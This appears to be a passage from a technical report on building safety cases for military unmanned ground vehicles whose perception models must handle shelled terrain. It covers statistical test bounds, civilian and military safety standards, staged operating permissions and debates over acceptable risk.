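*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* tried a related method on street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon. The researchers set a separate threshold for each predicted class and tested three networks with error targets from 1% to 10%. For the "path" class, the DINOv2 network met every target. SegFormer, which did best of the three Cityscapes models on WarNav, missed them all, with reported errors of at least 35%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 93% precision also reported for the class, so the exact number deserves little weight. The researchers still conclude that the uncertainty scores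 failed to capture SegFormer's errors on path.

These tests used images from the same city for calibration and testing. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, uncertainty predicted error less well and the risk control was less effective. The researchers recommend monitoring and recalibrating whenever the setting changes. Recalibration needs labelled images from the new setting, which a unit on its first mission does not have.

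### How much a clean test proves

A direct test avoids most of these assumptions. If a model fails independently with probability $p$ on each trial, its chance of passing $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred images without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The same rule works for distance, so 20 km without a failure allows up to 0.15 failures per km. At that rate, a vehicle would average three failures every 20 km. A vehicle would have to drive 3,000 km without a failure to show that it fails less than once per 1,000 km. One failure in the test raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

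Only images that show a crater test whether a model can detect one. If 15 of the 100 images show a crater and the model detects all 15, the upper bound on its rate of missed craters is 18%.

Even a 3% miss rate can be too high. On a route with 30 craters in the vehicle's path, a model that misses each crater independently with a probability of 3% has a 60% chance of missing at least one. To show that this chance of a miss on the route is below 5%, a developer would need the model to detect about 1,750 craters in a row.

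Images from the same scene count for less than independent ones. If each scene supplies $m$ images and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 100 images come in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 40 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 3% to about 7%. If the four results in each group are always the same, there are only 25 trials and the bound is 11%. An hour of video at 10 frames per second gives 36,000 frames, but if the vehicle passed only 40 craters, the test of crater detection has at most 40 trials.

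Choosing a model for its test results also makes those results weaker evidence. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such models, and their results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one has no failures. The 3% bound does not hold for a model chosen this way, which needs a new test on fresh images. The same applies to a model that the developer has adjusted after seeing its failures.

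All these bounds apply only to ground like the ground in the test, so an error-free test at a quarry is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a village. A few labels from the village can be more informative than thousands from elsewhere. An operator could pick 50 random patches from the first camera images and check the model's label for each by eye, which would take minutes. If five were wrong, the error rate on that ground would be between 3% and 22%, with 95% confidence. This range is wide and covers only what the camera has already photographed and the operator can judge by eye, but the estimate requires no assumption about how the village differs from the training data.

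## Building a safety case before local images exist

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it in nearly the same way. A unit about to enter a shelled village can state the use precisely, but it can describe the setting only as it was last observed. Developers can still build part of the argument from tests at home and identify which parts must wait for local images.

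### What the civilian standards need

ISO 21448, published as *Road vehicles* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate specification or performance. It applies if the camera and computer work as designed but the network labels a crater as road, whereas a burnt-out lidar falls under ISO 26262.

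The standard's 2022 edition is still current. *Road vehicles* (2026), ISO's public record of the revision, shows that it was an early-stage working draft in July. The standard applies to series-production road vehicles, so a UGV manufacturer would be using its method voluntarily.

Under that method, developers fix the hazardous situations they know about and search for those they don't. They then estimate the remaining risk and recommend for or against release. For craters, the risk depends on how many are in the vehicle's path and on the miss rate, the share it fails to avoid. If the miss rate is 1% and misses are independent, the chance of driving into at least one crater is about 5% with five craters in the path and 39% with fifty. The unit knows neither the number of craters nor the miss rate for the village. A carmaker would send a test fleet to narrow the estimates, but the unit's first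 vehicle to collect evidence there will already be on a mission.

UL 4600, now in its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is built around the safety case. It suits UGVs better than ISO 21448 in some ways, since UL's *Intent and key principles* extends it to mining, farming and other vehicles, and its scope includes physical attacks such as damage to sensors. It also covers outside services that affect the vehicle's safety, so if a drone photographs the route beforehand, the safety case includes the drone and the age of its pictures.

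UL wrote UL 4600 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard requires the vehicle to hand over control correctly, but it does not cover whether the human is alert and takes over well. A UGV that relies on a remote operator therefore needs a separate argument about the operator. The ISO 21448 draft does cover remote users whose actions could create a hazard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), a technical paper from the engineering society SAE, argues that highly automated vehicles need both kinds of standard.

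Two further documents deal with the learned model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and treats their datasets as needing their own safety requirements. AMLAS, a 2021 method from the University of York, has six stages: defining the model's safety role, setting its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

An AMLAS user would first turn a requirement for the vehicle into one for the model. "The vehicle must not enter a crater at least 1 m wide" might become "from 7 m away, the model must label most of the crater as not drivable for 99 out of 100 such craters". The user then has to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Cityscapes fails on relevance and completeness because it shows intact streets and has no crater class.

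AMLAS also calls for verification data that played no part in training. WarNav's 200 labelled photographs could be used to verify performance on war damage in general, provided nobody has tuned the model on them. However, they were not taken with this vehicle's camera and don't show this village.

### Military rules

The best-known US rule on military autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), barely covers how a UGV drives. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to a supply or evacuation robot, no matter how much of the driving its software does. Mounting a machine gun on the robot brings it under the directive, but the directive mainly concerns weapons that engage the wrong targets. If a soldier picks each target, the robot counts as a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review, even when its software does all the driving.

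Under the directive, an armed robot that picks its own targets generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It must be approved again if its intended environment differs so much that the original review no longer covers it. This is the closest the directive comes to addressing the domain gap. Someone still has to judge whether a town after a week of shelling differs "substantially" from the one in the tests, and senior officials can't repeat the review as fast as shelling changes the terrain.

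The directive also requires safety work under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general safety standard, which also covers unarmed equipment. The standard ranks each hazard by severity and probability. Losing a robot worth less than $100,000 and its load of food in a crater falls in the lowest severity category, but the same accident falls in the highest if the robot is carrying a wounded soldier who could die. The probability depends on the same unknown miss rate.

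The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June and review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since the deadline passed in September.

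US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He also warned that adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. An adversary could fool a UGV's perception with something as simple as a trench hidden under netting and loose earth, which statistics on shell craters would not cover.

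Britain's rules, JSP 936, are broader. The Ministry of Defence published them in November 2024, and they apply to AI across defence, whether or not the system carries a weapon. They therefore cover supply robots, and a team following the rules would still need evidence of how its robot performs where soldiers use it.

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an aid organisation later used the same robot to evacuate civilians, the Act could apply. A manufacturer that hopes to sell to both militaries and aid organisations has a reason to keep records to civilian standards from the start.

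### An operational design domain for ground that changes

An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a car, it might be motorways in daylight without snow. The road type will not have changed by the time the car arrives, and the car can check whether it is daylight.

A planner might define a UGV's operational design domain (ODD) as "dirt tracks with no crater wider than 1 m". Suppose the route fits this definition in the latest drone images and gains one new crater every two days on average. If the vehicle arrives 12 hours after the drone, there is a 22% chance that at least one new crater has appeared, which could put part of the route outside the ODD. The vehicle can discover this only by detecting the crater, and the safety case is supposed to establish that it can do so.

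Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues note that even a human expert finds it difficult to assess how much two war-damaged scenes differ, because the ground has so little regular structure. A developer who tested in one ruined village therefore can't simply declare that the next one is similar enough.

Including craters in the ODD avoids the circularity but requires evidence about craters. A partial solution is to define the ODD by conditions that the vehicle or the unit can check without the perception model, such as speed, slope, daylight, the age of the drone pictures, and any report of shelling since the drone flew. The drawback is that units will cancel many missions that would have gone well.

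The ODD also has to cover shelling that starts while the vehicle is on its way. A car's usual fallback is to stop, but a UGV would often do better to turn round and follow its own tracks back, because that ground was passable a few minutes earlier.

### The crater claim, argued in full

For example, the manufacturer of a small UGV might want to claim that, within its ODD, the vehicle will not drive into a crater at least 1 m wide. The UGV has sensors 0.5 m above the ground, a top speed of 2 m/s and wheels that a hole 1 m wide could trap. The claim depends on five sub-claims.

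| Sub-claim | Tests possible at home | What only the site can show |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect the crater from 6.6 m away | Driving towards craters dug in several soils | Flooding, rims and vegetation around real craters |
| The vehicle can stop within that distance | Braking on wet and dry ground | How slippery the route is that day |
| Lidar catches craters that the camera model labels as road | Running both sensors on the same dug craters | How often both miss the same crater |
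| The vehicle stops when it can't rule out a hole | Blocked sensors, puddles, shadows | How often it stops for nothing |
| An operator takes over after it stops | Drills over a deliberately poor link | Jamming and delay along the route |

**Detection range.** The 6.6 m comes from the geometry of negative obstacles and assumes a detector that needs the hole to span 0.01 radians. The formula gives only how much of the hole is in view, and the detector in the Mississippi State simulations missed a hole of this width every time. The manufacturer therefore has to dig craters and test its own system. The results should transfer fairly well to other countries, because dry holes have much the same shape everywhere. They don't show whether the system can detect flooded craters or craters with higher rims than those tested.

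**Stopping.** At 2 m/s on firm ground, with a quarter-second reaction time, the vehicle stops within 2.8 m. In mud, with a two-second reaction time, it needs 7.0 m, which is too far. Capping the speed at 1.8 m/s reduces this to 6.4 m. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the vehicle can't stop at any speed on a muddy descent steeper than about 11°, so the ODD has to exclude such slopes. The stopping sub-claim is the strongest of the five because it needs no images and the operator can check the friction with a hard stop at the start of the mission.

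The manufacturer can depend less on the missing local images by using lidar to measure the shape of the ground independently of the camera. The camera model may add obstacles, but it may never mark ground as safe where the lidar has detected a hole. A camera model that labels every crater as road then does no harm wherever the lidar works.

A second sensor also reduces the amount of testing needed. In the earlier example of a route with 30 craters, showing a miss rate of about 0.17% required about 1,750 successes in a row. If camera and lidar fail independently, each can miss about 4% of craters and the pair will still meet that rate. Showing this takes only about 70 successes in a row for each sensor, at slightly lower overall confidence.

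It is hard to show that the camera model and the lidar fail independently. Suppose 10% of the craters are full of water, and both sensors miss all of those. The camera model also misses 10% of the dry craters and the lidar misses 5% of them, independently of each other. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 19% and 14.5% gives 2.8%, but the true rate at which both miss is 10.5%. The manufacturer can't correct for this without knowing how many of the village's craters hold water. Treating all standing water as impassable would help if the vehicle could recognise it, but the vehicle might then be unable to move on a wet road.

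Some shared failures are easier to detect. *Perception of Unstructured Environments for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* (Heide, 2022) combines perception with validation at every level, beginning with confidence checks on the raw camera and lidar data. These checks could detect a failing sensor, such as a camera with mud on its lens, but not a wrong label on a clear image.

**Stopping when unsure.** A vehicle that stops at every doubtful patch will avoid nearly all craters, so this sub-claim supports the argument even without local images. But each false stop leaves the vehicle standing in the open. A 5 km route takes 42 minutes at 2 m/s, and a two-minute false stop every 200 m would add another 50 minutes. Driving in the area is the only way to find out whether false stops come every 200 m or every 2 km.

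At 2 m/s, the vehicle covers 6.6 m in 3.3 seconds. An operator with a delayed, grainy picture has little chance of noticing a crater and braking in that time, so the vehicle has to stop before handing over control. The handover also needs a working link, so the safety case should not rely on the operator on any stretch where the link could fail.

Without local images, the manufacturer can defend a narrower claim about dry craters with low rims, approached at up to 1.8 m/s on gentle slopes. If its vehicle avoids all 60 independent dug craters in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. At that rate, the chance of entering at least one crater is about 10% on a route with two in the way and 79% on a route with 30. The first mission should therefore follow a route where a recent drone flight shows very few craters.

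### Widening permission as data arrives

The three phases of model adaptation described by Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues can also serve as stages for granting permission to operate. The stages below are illustrative, and the last goes beyond their scheme.

| Stage | Local evidence | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | Drone pictures less than an hour old | Carry cargo at up to 1.8 m/s past a few craters, with the lidar able to overrule the camera |
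| After one mission | Recordings, and an operator's check of 50 random patches | Drive more of the same route without an operator watching |
| After repeated missions | Dozens of different craters avoided, and labelled images kept only for testing | Go faster, and let the camera clear grass that the lidar marked as an obstacle |
| Later | A log of every departure, stop and loss | Carry a casualty when the alternatives are worse |

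The record should count different craters rather than missions. On a route that gains a crater every two days, a unit meets about 30 new ones in two months. If its vehicle avoids them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 10%. Ten units with the same equipment could pool records of 300 craters and bring the bound down to 1%.

Pooling recordings depends on who holds them. Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, find that private companies now collect and manage much battlefield data. They reviewed the policies of NATO, its members and the Five Eyes intelligence allies, and found that only Germany, the UK and the US had published policies giving them some control over such data. Only the US had policies for using it to improve AI, and disputes over intellectual property undermined those policies. If manufacturers don't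 share their recordings, each has to wait until it has recorded 300 craters itself.

After the camera model is retrained, its earlier successes are weaker evidence of how it will perform. The lidar's record remains valid as long as nobody changes its software or mounting. This is another reason to rely on the lidar in the early stages and expand the camera model's permissions later, once its record supports them.

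The vehicle's permission to operate also has to be reduced when conditions change. After fresh shelling, a thaw or a sensor replacement, the vehicle should go back at least one stage until a drone has flown the route again. ISO 21448 has a clause on watching for problems during operation, and Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for changes in the environment that call for new tests of a weapon.

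Such monitoring may not happen in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, reviewed 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but staged release can't work unless someone checks the logs.

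### How much risk is acceptable

The goal of ISO 21448 is to avoid "unreasonable" risk, and people disagree about what is reasonable at the front. Some compare the robot with the soldier or medic who would otherwise make the trip, a test safety engineers call a positive risk balance. If the alternative is two soldiers in a pickup, a robot that fails one trip in five may be acceptable, because a failure usually means losing only a machine and its load. Waiting for better evidence also puts soldiers at risk, since they keep making the trips in the meantime.

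US policy leans this way. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants to speed up fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028. In an October letter reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, two officials leading the effort wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut.

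The other side replies that evidence of how a robot performs in combat exists only after people have been exposed to the risk, and that the comparison counts only the people the robot protects. Soldiers may have to go out to recover a stuck robot. Civilians on the road gain nothing from the soldier's safety, and a wounded passenger is exposed to every perception error.

The case for carrying a passenger depends heavily on the estimated risks. Suppose four stretcher bearers each run a 3% risk of death, and the casualty has a 10% risk if they carry him or 25% in a robot that might get stuck. The expected number of deaths is 0.22 with the bearers and 0.25 with the robot. If drones raise each bearer's risk to 5%, the expected number with the bearers rises to 0.30, and the robot becomes the safer option overall. The break-even point is a 3.75% risk per bearer.

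Critics can object to summing the risks, because this makes a wounded man accept more than twice the risk so that others face less, and he may be unconscious and unable to consent. Supporters answer that often no bearers can reach him, and if waiting would carry a 40% risk of death, the robot is better for him too. This answer holds only when bearers can't reach him, so it supports approving casualty transport one mission at a time. A blanket approval would also cover days when a crew could have gone.

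The positive risk balance is convincing for a robot carrying food along an empty track, but it has much less support near people. Supporters can point out that a soldier racing to escape drones may also run over a civilian. Testing that argument would require comparing how often robots and human drivers hit people per kilometre on such roads, and neither figure appears to be public.

The two camps also disagree about when to stop. If waiting for an operator carries a 5% chance of losing the vehicle to a drone, and driving into a crater carries a 50% chance of losing it, then driving on is safer whenever the chance of a crater ahead is below 10%. A civilian car would stop at a much lower chance, so supporters of the comparison want a UGV to stop less readily.

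One objection is that the 10% threshold is reliable only if the software's probabilities are accurate, and nobody has checked them on this terrain. The calculation also considers only the risk to the vehicle. If the patch the software is unsure about could be a person lying in the road, a 10% threshold is far too high.

A reasonable compromise would be to set two thresholds, so that the vehicle keeps driving over ground that is probably firm but stops for anything that might be a person. This works if the model can separate uncertainty about the ground from uncertainty about whether a person is there, but it may classify a wounded soldier in muddy clothing as a heap of earth.
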